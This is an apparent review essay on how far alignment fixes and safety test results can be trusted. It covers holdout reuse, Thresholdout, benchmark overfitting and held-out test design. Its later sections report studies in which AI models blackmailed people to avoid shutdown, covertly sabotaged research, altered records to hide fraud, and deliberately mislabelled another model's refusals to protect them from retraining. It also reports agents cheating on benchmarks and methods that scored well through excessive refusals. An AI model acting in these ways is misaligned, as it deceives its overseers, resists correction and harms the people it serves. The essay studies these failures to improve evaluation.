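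Its guaranteed error grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries, but it shrinks slowly as the number of test cases, n, increases. With 200 cases and 150 entries, the theorem allows an error of about 0.6, which is too large to be useful. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 36,000 cases. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of cases must also grow in proportion to the number of accounts a competitor holds. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) improved the guarantee somewhat by adding randomness, so that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^0.4 instead of 1/n^(1/3).

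#### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues designed a more flexible method called Thresholdout. Researchers can study a training set freely, but they can use the holdout set only through a program:

1. The researchers ask a question, such as how often their model is right.
2. The program works out the answer on both sets.
3. If the two answers differ by less than a threshold, which the program varies slightly at random, it gives the answer from the training set.
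4. If they differ by more, it gives the answer from the holdout set with some random noise added, and takes one off a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

Researchers who are not overfitting learn almost nothing about the holdout set, so they can keep querying it for a very long time. In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout's accuracy figures were wrong by at most about 4 percentage points, compared with 13 for the ordinary holdout set.

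Safety tests have far too few cases for the formal guarantee. The theorem requires more than 1.4 million holdout cases to answer 150 questions with an error of at most 0.1 and 95% confidence, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use, and their own simulation worked with 10,000 cases.

### Less overfitting than theory allowed

In 2019 overlapping teams at the University of California, Berkeley published three studies that found much less overfitting to public test sets than the worst-case theory allowed. Machine learning researchers had by then reused some of these test sets for nearly a decade, and many expected the scores to be badly inflated.

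In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They collected 10,000 new photographs from the same website and period as the originals and copied the original selection process. Every model did worse on the new photographs, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%.

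But the models kept almost the same order, and each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. The newest models also lost slightly less than the older ones. If researchers had been overfitting more and more, the newest models should have lost the most, because their designers had seen the most earlier results.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were probably just a little harder. They had asked paid workers which photographs matched each label. When they used the photographs that workers picked most often, the models scored about 2 points higher than on the original test. Their results do not rule out that reuse had inflated every model's score by the same amount.

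Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) made a cleaner comparison in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, splits each test set in two. Competitors see their scores on the public part throughout the contest, but scores on the private part decide the winner. In most competitions the split is random, so harder questions in the private part can't explain a drop in score.

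Roelofs and colleagues examined 120 competitions, some with tens of thousands of entries, and found little sign of overfitting. Even among the highest-scoring entries, the effect on accuracy was typically below one percentage point. The exceptions mostly had very small test sets or non-random splits. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test cases.

Mania and colleagues offer one explanation for these results, which is that testing similar models gives researchers fewer chances to get a high score by luck. They compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were, on average, both right or both wrong on 85% of the photographs. If the models had made their mistakes independently, the figure would have been 62%. In the earlier example of 150 techniques with a true pass rate of 50%, the best would score about 55% instead of 59% if each pair agreed on 85% of cases.

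Researchers may also have been following something like the Ladder without knowing it. Blum and Hardt suggest that a field behaves this way if its researchers pay attention only to results that clearly beat the previous best.

### Private testing and contamination

These studies covered tests where researchers competed fairly openly and trained their models on known data. Many recent tests of language models meet neither condition.

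*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into a public ranking. Singh and colleagues found that the site let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4.

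To see how much a company could gain by publishing only its best score, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and models from four other companies or laboratories ranked between the two entries. The difference was well within the margin of error, but a company that can publish the higher score benefits from that error. Two versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies that benefited, and they disclose this in the paper.

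Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once. An alignment developer could follow the first recommendation by reporting how many versions of a technique it tried and how each one did. M's record of 60, 12 and 0 failures would meet this standard if there were no other versions.

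Data from Chatbot Arena can also help a company prepare its models. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data, keeping the total amount fixed. Raising the Chatbot Arena share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

A related problem is contamination, in which a model's training data include test questions or material much like them. Hardt argues that this now threatens even model rankings, which held up in the ImageNet era. Companies train language models on vast amounts of internet text, so outsiders don't know which tests a model's training data covered. A worse model may rank higher because its training data included more material like the test.

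Hardt's solution is to train every model on the same relevant examples before the test. This makes sense for a mathematics exam, but it would ruin most alignment tests. If a developer trained every model to admit that a tool had failed, they might all pass M's 200 scenarios, and the results wouldn't show which models were honest before that training.

### Whether small safety tests deserve the same trust

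The ImageNet and Kaggle results could reasonably reassure a developer about reusing test cases. Thousands of people spent years trying to improve their scores on those tests without making the tests much less reliable, whereas M's researchers tried only three versions. These versions started from the same model and had similar training, so they probably failed in many of the same scenarios. The majority-vote trick also has no direct equivalent here, because it works by uncovering hidden answers. M's researchers already knew the right behaviour in every scenario and only had to get the model to adopt it.

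Recht and colleagues suggest that another safeguard may be the limited range of models that ordinary training methods can produce. Researchers can't choose a model that behaves well in scenario 37 and badly everywhere else. If the same is true of alignment training, fixing how a model handles failed tools in general may be easier than fixing 200 separate cases.

But M's test is much smaller than those that gave the reassuring results. It has 200 scenarios, while the original ImageNet test has 50,000 photographs and Roelofs and colleagues suggest a minimum of 10,000 cases. One of their exceptions had a public test set of only 90 cases. Another had about 4,000 cases in total, but these were brain recordings from seven people, so the test was effectively much smaller than it looked. M's 200 scenarios have a similar weakness because they all share one plot.

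Kaggle competitors also learn less from each attempt, because they see only a score, while M's researchers had transcripts. Two rounds of revision based on transcripts could fit a technique to its test more closely than hundreds of rounds based only on a score.

The two kinds of test also serve different purposes. ImageNet's rankings held up well, but its absolute scores did not, even though Recht and colleagues copied the original process as carefully as they could. Reliable rankings are enough for choosing between two techniques. But a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often it will fail, and a scoring error that hardly matters in a competition could be serious here. A model that deceives its users in 1% of a million conversations deceives them 10,000 times.

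The older studies therefore reasonably support using a small safety test to identify the better of two techniques when the gap between them is large, but they give little reason to believe that a technique with no failures on the test has a failure rate near zero.

The developer of M can deal with most of this fairly easily. It could have people who had not worked on M write 200 new scenarios about failed tools, and run the finished model on them once. If M passed all 200, and they were a fair sample of such situations, the developer could be 95% confident that M's failure rate in them was below 1.5%, however many times the researchers had reused the old scenarios. But the developer would still not know whether M lies about other things, such as reading a contract.

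## How separate a held-out test has to be

The value of a held-out test depends partly on how much its cases differ from those used in design. Hiding the test cases stops the designers from fitting M to them, but they may still closely resemble the old ones. For example, M could pass all of two hundred held-out scenarios about failed tools even if it worked only on scenarios of that kind.

### Five degrees of separation

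Test cases can come from five kinds of source, listed here roughly in order of their distance from the design cases.

| Source of the test cases | Example for M | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| A random split of one set | The developer writes 400 failed-tool scenarios and locks away a random 200 | M fixes these cases and others with the same plot |
| A new dataset for the same failure | Another team's scenarios about unfinished work, including the unread contract | M fixes this kind of failure, at least in conversation |
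| A new format | The model marks tasks as done or not done in a project tracker instead of answering a user | M fixes this kind of failure in the model's actions as well as its words |
| A different cause of the same failure | The company using the assistant has told it to hide faults from customers | M fixes this kind of failure whatever brings it about |
| A failure discovered after M was final | Misconduct that nobody had recorded when M's training ended | A little support for trusting the model in use |

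A random split has the strongest mathematical support, because the error bounds for reused tests assume that the cases are sampled randomly from the situations that matter. But here those situations all involve failed tools.

A new dataset can expose weaknesses that a random split would miss. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model with several standard alignment methods and tested its safety on questions from the training source and from two other collections. When trained with ORPO, the model was much less safe on the other collections, while two of the other methods held up better.

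A test on new data is no longer held out if the designers keep seeing their results on it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the human researchers had reached 0.23 after a week of tuning known methods, and the agents reached 0.97. Some of the test questions came from different sources than the training data, but the agents could submit answers as often as they liked and see their score each time, so the test was in effect a development set.

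Wen and colleagues then tried two of the agents' ideas on more distant tasks, mathematics and computer code, adjusting only the settings. One idea worked on both, and the other only on mathematics. When they tried a leading idea on one of Anthropic's production models, it gained half a percentage point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they applied it badly, so this result doesn't prove that the idea fails at scale. Still, the idea's earlier score of 0.78 would have been a poor forecast of the production result.

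#### From words to actions

A change of format matters because developers increasingly use language models as agents that act through software tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five models the same harmful requests in a plain chat and in a setting with tools, such as one for changing a student's grade. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. The automatic checks for unsafe calls flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs, so false alarms can't explain much of this difference. But the tool versions also named the tools to use, so the wording changed along with the format. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found the same pattern in six leading models, even when their instructions stressed safety.

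Those studies tested finished models. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, tested whether a fix carries over from plain text to tool use. They trained seven models to refuse 80 harmful requests in plain text, with no tools in the training data, then gave them different harmful requests along with a tool for fetching web pages. In three models, the training reduced tool calls on harmful requests by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, and the models still used the tool for nearly all harmless requests.

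The other four results were harder to interpret. Two models stopped using the tool even for harmless requests, one used it less often for such requests, and one produced garbled tool calls. Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once and call the experiment a pilot. It suggests that correcting what a model says can sometimes also change what it does, but a developer would have to check this for each model.

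#### Other causes and later discoveries

The same failure can have several causes, and a fix for one may not work on another. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, for example, distinguish a model that lies under pressure from one that lies because someone told it to.

Even if M is a broad fix, the claim that its model does not deceive users in other situations may be false. M might remove the model's tendency to hide disappointing truths, for example, but the model might still lie for a company that asks it to. If a test showed this, it would refute the claim without showing that M is narrow. The developer also needs a correct diagnosis to know which cases share a cause. If the model hides whatever would disappoint its user, the unread contract and the failed tools are cases of the same problem. Otherwise, the contract may be a separate problem.

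In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios and found that models that did well on one kind of good behaviour tended to do well on others, with self-preservation as the main exception. This correlation between models could arise simply because some developers work harder on every kind of failure, so it doesn't show that fixing one failure in a model would improve the rest.

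A failure that nobody knew about when M was final can't have influenced its design, so we don't need to ask what the researchers had read or remembered. It may still closely resemble an old failure, in which case its late discovery adds little evidence. If testers discover the failure in the model trained with M, then M has already failed to prevent it. A fairer test would use a failure that they discovered in another model and then tried on the one trained with M. Passing one such test rules out one more way for the model to go wrong. Trusting the model in use would take many such passes, along with representative samples of real conversations.

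### The automated-researcher study

Chen and colleagues used several of these degrees of separation in an experiment on whether AI agents could devise training that reduces ten well-known failures, including deception, sycophancy and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure they chose a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, that had plenty of room to improve.

Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to two days. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour and saw how it scored on three to five benchmarks. They could read one another's results. In a typical search, the agents scored about 150 methods.

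A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, an ordinary average would give it 60%, but the geometric mean gives it zero. The agents therefore had to improve on every benchmark. They never saw the test questions, and they were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model.

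Before each run, the agent had to describe its method and explain why it should work. The system froze this text before that run's results came in, so the agent could not make up a better reason afterwards. This safeguard is useful, but it does not turn the results into predictions, because by the time an agent wrote its hundredth description, it had seen how the earlier methods scored. Similarly, M's researchers had read 60 transcripts before writing their second version.

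Chen and colleagues then added three tests that the agents had not optimised:

- a hidden benchmark for each failure
- a Petri audit, with a grade from 1 (safe) to 10 for the worst behaviour in each conversation
- the same training method applied to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large

#### What carried over

The agents improved their scores on all ten failures. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The top-scoring method for each failure also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the gains held on the larger models. In the audits, the chosen methods did better than the untrained model for almost every failure and length of conversation. Chen and colleagues excluded the 2.4% of runs in which they caught an agent cheating.

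The size of the improvement did not always carry over. On deception, the best method closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks that the agents optimised. In a set of 100 audits, the chosen method lowered the deception grade only from 7.5 to about 5.7, a little over a quarter of the way to a perfect 1. The two scales are not strictly comparable, partly because the audit grade is based on the worst moment in a conversation. The audit grade for hidden instructions fell much further, from 8.7 to 2.1.

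For these two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited lower-ranked methods. On deception, a mid-ranked method got a grade of 5.4, about the same as the winner, so the extra optimisation between the middle and the top brought no measurable benefit in the audit. A method near the bottom got 8.1, which was worse than no training, even though it had slightly improved the benchmark score. With only four methods for each failure, this evidence is suggestive at best, and Chen and colleagues offer several explanations, including that such small models may not be able to get much safer. But the results fit the idea that the last gains on a development set are the least likely to carry over.

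The agents' methods also beat the best ideas of experienced human researchers on all seven failures where the two were compared. That comparison used the benchmarks the agents had optimised for. The humans submitted their ideas without seeing any scores, while the agents could pick the best of about 150 attempts in each search. Chen and colleagues accept that this biases the agents' scores upwards and do not treat the comparison as a direct contest.

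#### Optimising a single benchmark

The most useful result for judging M comes from a side experiment in which Chen and colleagues repeated the search for hidden instructions but let the agents see their scores on only one benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%. The negative figure means the training made the model worse.

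Chen and colleagues repeated this on a larger scale with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's refusals. Three teams of eight agents each worked on a different benchmark, and every team improved its score. But when the researchers ran the three winning methods on benchmarks those teams had not seen, the average change was close to zero.

These agents had found methods that suited the general style of one benchmark. They had not memorised the test questions, because nobody had shown them those questions. A random split of the benchmark would probably not have revealed the problem, because the held-out questions would have had the same style.

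M's researchers used 200 scenarios that share one plot, so they were in much the same position as the single-benchmark teams. These experiments are a reason to lower the probability that M is a broad fix, though they involved much smaller models and methods that ran for half an hour. They also suggest varying the cases used in design, a remedy that doesn't depend on secrecy.

Making a test more separate doesn't fix every problem. In the jailbreak experiment, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests scored far better than the rest. On one benchmark, they closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for the methods that passed a check for excessive refusals. They would have scored better on a hidden set of harmful requests too, so the test also has to include harmless ones.

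Side effects can also go undetected. The main experiment rejected a method only if its training clearly damaged the model's general abilities. All ten chosen methods made their models worse at following detailed instructions, by about 10 to 12 percentage points for five of the failures. These drops were within the margin of error, so they did not count as clear damage.

### Validation set and final test

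Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmark in two ways, and its results mean different things in each. It was a clean test of the top-scoring method, because they had picked that method using only the benchmarks the agents could see.

For the audits and the larger models, they chose the leading method that did best on the hidden benchmark. This made the benchmark a validation set, a set of cases used to choose between finished candidates. The audit is therefore a cleaner, final test of the chosen method than the benchmark.

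When a method is chosen for its high score on a validation set, that score tends to overstate its true pass rate. The effect is probably small here because Chen and colleagues chose from only the top three methods. If three methods were equally good and their results independent, the highest score on 200 questions would overstate the true pass rate by about 3 percentage points on average. Choosing from all 150 would have made the overstatement much larger.

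Chen and colleagues used Petri audits as a final test in their main study, but as a development set in a later experiment. In that experiment, they had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, using the audits as the score to optimise. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best version closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the model that Anthropic released. This shows that the agent could raise the model's audit score a long way with little data. Because the agent had optimised the audit directly, the result is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere than the audits in the main study.

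### Tests that share a mechanism

Chen and colleagues also deliberately limited the hidden benchmarks to ones that probe the same mechanism as the benchmarks the agents optimised. The hidden deception benchmarks all concern lying under pressure rather than lying on instruction.

The rule makes sense because the question was whether a fix carries over to unfamiliar cases. A test in which the failure had another cause would have mixed this up with whether the fix also solves a different problem. Within this rule, the amount of separation varied. For power seeking, the hidden cases were unseen games from the collection that the agents had optimised on. For most failures, they came from a new dataset, and for hidden instructions, they were also set in an environment with tools.

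The Petri audits targeted the same mechanisms in new situations. So if the agents fixed lying under pressure but not lying on instruction, the hidden benchmark, the audits and the larger model could all still give good results. Those three results together are about equally likely whether the training stops deception in general or only deception under pressure, so the likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses is about 1.

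Chen and colleagues name unknown and rare failures as the first potential problem for automated work of this kind, because an agent can't improve a score that doesn't exist. They suggest, among other things, training a model on the records of past generations of AI systems to forecast which failures will appear in the next. They did not test whether the improvements persist after long further training on other tasks. They first published the study in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title describes the evidence better because it drops "Reliably" and limits the claim to "Well-characterized" failures.

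### Judgments that no benchmark settles

Chen and colleagues chose these ten failures partly because of a warning from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that AI agents could produce a convincing but badly mistaken case that a new model is safe, even without trying to deceive anyone.

Their argument starts from a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have a clear standard of success that fuzzy tasks lack. On some fuzzy tasks, human judgment is systematically wrong. Researchers cannot safely give a very powerful AI the chance to cause a disaster to see whether it does, so they have to rely on proxies, such as honesty tests. Judging how well a proxy predicts what the AI would do with that chance is itself a fuzzy task where human judgment can be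 systematically wrong.

Human researchers make such mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to find, because training rewards agents for work that human reviewers approve. This makes the errors that reviewers notice rarer, so more of the remaining errors are ones they miss.

Chen and colleagues reply that their agents work on a crisp task. In the first version of the study, they wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". In the later version, they write more cautiously that benchmarks or evaluations chosen in advance decide this, instead of open-ended human judgment. That fairly describes how the agents were scored, but people still had to decide which behaviours count as one failure, whether a benchmark really measures it and which benchmarks share a mechanism. The agents in the single-benchmark runs also had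 objective scores, so their results show how much depends on these choices.

Bowkis and colleagues also worry about adding up evidence. If ten studies suggest that a model is safe but all rely on the same mistaken assumption, they may be worth little more than one. Suppose each study has an 80% chance of a reassuring result if the model is safe and a 20% chance if it is not. Ten reassuring results would then favour safety by about a million to one. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case each study has an 80% chance of a reassuring result whether or not the model is safe. The ten results then favour safety by only about 10 to 1, and more studies of the same kind could not raise the ratio above that.

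A developer who tested M on a random split, a new dataset and a new format would face the same problem if all three tests depended on the same diagnosis. Adding one test that did not depend on that diagnosis could be more useful than adding several that did.

In most sciences, later results eventually expose such errors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI alignment can't count on this, because a mistaken safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. They are mainly concerned with future systems more capable than people, and accept that misbehaviour in today's models is often easy to catch. It may be reasonable to release an office assistant that lies about tool failures, then watch for new failures and correct them. But if a model could do serious harm the first time it fails, testing can't wait until after release. Its developer would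 need people who had no part in designing the technique to look for new kinds of failure after training and before release.

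## Whether a fix for a known failure carries over to new ones

In fictional tests, Anthropic's models blackmailed people, for example to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues tried several kinds of training to stop this, then checked whether the fix worked elsewhere. Two of these methods scored equally well on the known scenarios but differed on a wider assessment.

### Training on near-copies of the test

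The researchers measured misconduct with three kinds of scenario, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Each gave the model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time on average.

The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on scenarios that closely resembled the test. They had Claude write tens of thousands of these and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. This training removed only about a third of the failures, and Sonnet 4 still misbehaved 15% of the time.

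The researchers then improved the assistant's reasoning in the examples. While Claude was writing the responses, they gave it an extra instruction, for instance to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, which they deleted before training. The assistant still refused to misbehave, but now said more about its values and reasons. Training on these responses reduced the misconduct rate to about 3%. Nearly tripling the training data, to 85 million tokens (words or pieces of words), lowered it to about 1%.

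Training on near-copies of a test did not reduce misconduct on the wider measures of an automated audit. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

Anthropic trained two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on the near-copies. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, perhaps partly because the model recognised the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models, which Anthropic did not train on near-copies. The comparison is weak evidence on its own because these models differ in many other ways, but it fits the experiments on Sonnet 4.

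Kutasov and colleagues would use this kind of training only for narrow faults, such as a weakness to a particular jailbreak. Even for these faults, the benefit may not last, since defences tuned to published attacks have often failed against later ones.

### Training on advice to users

In the most effective training data, a user instead faces an ethical dilemma and asks the assistant for advice. In one example, a security engineer at a power grid asks how much of the network automated defences should be allowed to affect without human approval. The assistant has no goal of its own at stake and only has to advise the engineer well.

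Training on three million tokens of such advice reduced misconduct in the known scenarios to about 1%, the same rate as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies. The model trained on advice also had the least overall misconduct on an older version of Anthropic's wider alignment assessment, lower than the models trained on either the smaller or the larger set of near-copies.

Testing on the known scenarios could not distinguish these two fixes, but the 1% score is better evidence of a broad fix in the model trained on advice. That model's training examples did not resemble the test, so a narrow lesson would probably not have been enough to pass. The same reasoning applies to the experiment suggested earlier for M.

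Although the advice examples look very different from the test, they are not completely independent of the known failure, because the researchers aimed them at the same fault. They gave Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. They also gave it Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave, and asked for relevant principles. They then built the dilemmas around those principles.

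The comparison also changes both the subject of the training data and how the answers were written. A new instance of Claude rewrote every piece of advice to match the constitution more closely, but the researchers don't mention this step when describing how they made the near-copies. Without it, the model trained on advice misbehaved 19% of the time, hardly better than the original 22%. So changing the subject alone did not fix the problem, and better-written answers may explain part of the advantage over near-copies.

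Another concern is that the researchers tried many versions of the training data and compared them by their scores on the known scenarios, which makes those scenarios a development set. Kutasov and colleagues call the test "held out", but it was held out only from the training data, not from the choice between datasets. Choosing the best of many datasets is unlikely to explain a fall from 22% to 1%, though it could explain small differences among the best ones. The wider assessment influenced the choice less, so its result is better evidence, although the researchers tracked that assessment too.

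The advice results also don't fit well with the researchers' diagnosis. They concluded that the blackmail came mainly from a gap in safety training, which had been nearly all plain chat without software tools. As evidence, they found that scores on the known scenarios improved faster when some of the training conversations included tools, even though the tools were of no use there. But the advice examples were also plain chat, and they worked better than anything else. Perhaps the old chat data had lacked good reasoning as well as tools. Kutasov and colleagues call the result surprising and accept that they can't fully explain several of their findings.

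### A search for new failures

A fix for blackmail may not prevent other kinds of misconduct. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for other kinds in models from six developers. They invented situations in which an AI agent could do harm, simulated them with Petri and read the transcripts. They found four new kinds of failure.

| Failure | How often it happened |
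|---|---|
| Secretly sabotaging research that the model objected to | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 11 of 20 runs; Kimi K2.6: 1 of 20; ten other models: none in 200 runs |
| Altering company records to hide a user's fraud | From 0 of 20 runs (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash) to 20 of 20 (DeepSeek V4) |
| Knowingly giving another model's conduct the wrong label | Five Claude models: 62% to 86% of labels; four models from other developers: 1% to 14% |
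| Leaking confidential information about a safety problem | 0 to 3 of 20 runs, depending on the model |

The last row leaves out the behaviour that first caught the researchers' attention, in which Claude Opus 4.5 coached a hesitant employee to make the disclosure. They had no reliable way to count that automatically, so they counted only cases in which the model itself leaked the information.

All the Claude models in this search came after Anthropic had changed its training in response to the blackmail. They never covertly sabotaged the research in 100 runs, although they often interfered with it openly. They did much worse when asked to label conversations in which another model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. When the researchers told the models that an accurate label would help train such refusals away, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74% of the time. When they said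 instead that the wrong label would train refusals away, the rate fell to 3%.

It is debatable whether a fix for blackmail should have prevented this. A model that blackmails an engineer is often protecting itself, whereas these models were protecting behaviour they treated as morally right. Training that removes the first motive could easily leave the second. It might even strengthen the second, if learning to reason about ethics makes a model more ready to act on its own conclusions, but Lynch and colleagues did not test this. They also didn't run any Claude model from before the change in training, so their results can't show how much the new training helped. The results do refute the idea that a model with a clean blackmail score is trustworthy in general.

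Lynch and colleagues warn against treating their rates as fair estimates, because they were looking for failures and often tailored the scenarios to the models they were testing. A low failure rate for another model may mean only that nobody found the version of the scenario in which it would fail. For the labelling test, they also chose conversations involving values that Claude models tend to defend, which makes Claude look worse than its competitors. Twenty runs is also a small sample. Even if a model never fails in 20 independent runs of a scenario, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate there is below about 14%.

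If developers run next year's models on these scenarios, the same bias may account for part of any apparent improvement, because the researchers tailored the scenarios to the old models. Lynch and colleagues recommend fixed, shared versions of the scenarios that do not favour any developer's models.

Their labelling results also affect how far we can trust audits in which one AI model grades another. When they asked the Petri auditor to add a label to its report, and told it that an accurate label would train refusals away, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs. In the simpler grading task, a stricter definition of the labels reduced Claude Mythos Preview's errors from 86% to 7%, though the model then often declined to give a label. If a developer removes one fault from its model but the grader shares another of the model's faults, the audit could miss the failures that the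 fix left behind.

### Whether good character carries over

If developers can't anticipate every failure, they might try to teach a model good character in general and hope that it behaves well in situations nobody has thought of. One method is alignment midtraining. Developers train the model on documents about how a good AI behaves, after it has learned from ordinary text and before they train it as an assistant.

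Kutasov and colleagues used documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs, few if any of which concerned blackmail. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own responses and is rewarded for the better ones.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports less encouraging results from an experiment with three versions of a small reasoning model. One version was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing the right action, another on the same number about AIs choosing the wrong one, and the third skipped this stage. All three then had the same training in reasoning, mathematics and code, with no safety training.

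The effect of the training documents faded as the tests became less similar to them. On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the three versions of the model ranked in the expected order. On most conversation tests, it made little difference whether a model had been trained on documents about good or bad AIs, and both versions usually did at least as well as the one trained on neither. On tests in which the model acted as an agent, all three had about the same average score.

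The blackmail test was an exception, as the version trained on documents about good AIs did better on it. OpenAI had slightly adapted this test from the scenario Anthropic worked on. Blackmail may therefore be unusually easy to influence with documents, in which case Anthropic's fall from 65% to 19% would exaggerate how far the benefit spreads. But Anthropic's documents also improved scores on a wider audit, and Anthropic followed them with safety training, which OpenAI deliberately left out. The two experiments differ too much for one to refute the other.

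In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a model would follow rules that nobody had shown it how to apply. In a game they invented, a model chooses ships for a trade route according to a charter with seven rules. They trained the model first on many documents about the charter, then on examples that demonstrated only five of the rules. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a version that had not been trained on the documents. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. However, some of the documents included demonstrations of these two rules, and the benefit shrank when the researchers replaced those demonstrations with descriptions.

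A second experiment showed that a small change in the training data could greatly weaken the effect. Following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice in every training example. When the researchers tested the model on choices where the two conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. They then repeated the training with 2% of the examples changed to favour profit over the charter, and the figure fell to 13%. Yet in conversation the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer that only asked the model about its values would have missed the change.

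The experiment used an invented game, and Baines and colleagues note that their methods may not match those of leading companies. But the result is a good reason to test what a model does as well as what it says, particularly if later training might reward something else.

#### Rewarding good behaviour in another field

A later study from OpenAI found much broader benefits. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues wrote conversations to test fifteen good traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in twelve fields including health, law and engineering. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and rewarded responses that showed the traits. They then compared this model with one trained on only the usual data, using the same amount of computing power.

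The new model did better on 44 of 53 other alignment tests, and the average improvement across all 53 was about 9 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model was significantly worse on 3. When the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded only general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement on the ten representative tests they checked. So the benefit seems to come from the behaviour they rewarded and not just from the new subject matter.

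Their most useful experiment for judging M trained a model only on conversations about health. The model improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health, including tests of deception and of cheating on impossible programming tasks. On one set of those tasks, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. A fix that worked only in medical conversations could not have produced these gains.

The result should raise our confidence that honesty learned in one setting can spread to others. But expecting as much from M would be optimistic, because the health conversations covered many kinds of good behaviour in many situations, while M's examples are all about admitting that a tool has failed.

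Greater caution accounts for some of the gains. The new model refused 24% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13% for the other model, and its refusals in everyday conversations rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at questions that neither model had refused, the new one still did better on 19 of 20 tests. It also improved on 14 of 16 tests based on real user conversations. The average gain on those 16 tests was only 3.6 points, so the average over all 53 tests may be a poor guide to the benefit in ordinary use.

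It is also unclear how new the 53 tests were. They covered kinds of misconduct that researchers already knew about, and the traits came from familiar concerns in alignment research. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that a test of cheating in code and a test of truthfulness may depend on the same underlying honesty. They see this as part of their hypothesis, because a fix would spread through a common cause. That is reasonable, but it leaves the results as little evidence about failures with some other cause.

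### Fixes that work only in some settings

A fix can also work in many new situations and still fail in the setting where the model first learned to misbehave. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave safety training to models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks and had begun to misbehave in other ways. According to *Conditional misalignment*, this training, which used prompts resembling ordinary chat, removed the misconduct on chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent.

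*Conditional misalignment* describes a similar effect in a model trained on recipes. A fifth of the recipes were for fish dishes and contained poison, while the rest were harmless. The model gave no bad answers to ordinary questions. Its replies were harmless when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were harmful when the trip was a fishing trip. Mixing in harmless recipes had apparently confined the problem to conversations about fish and the sea.

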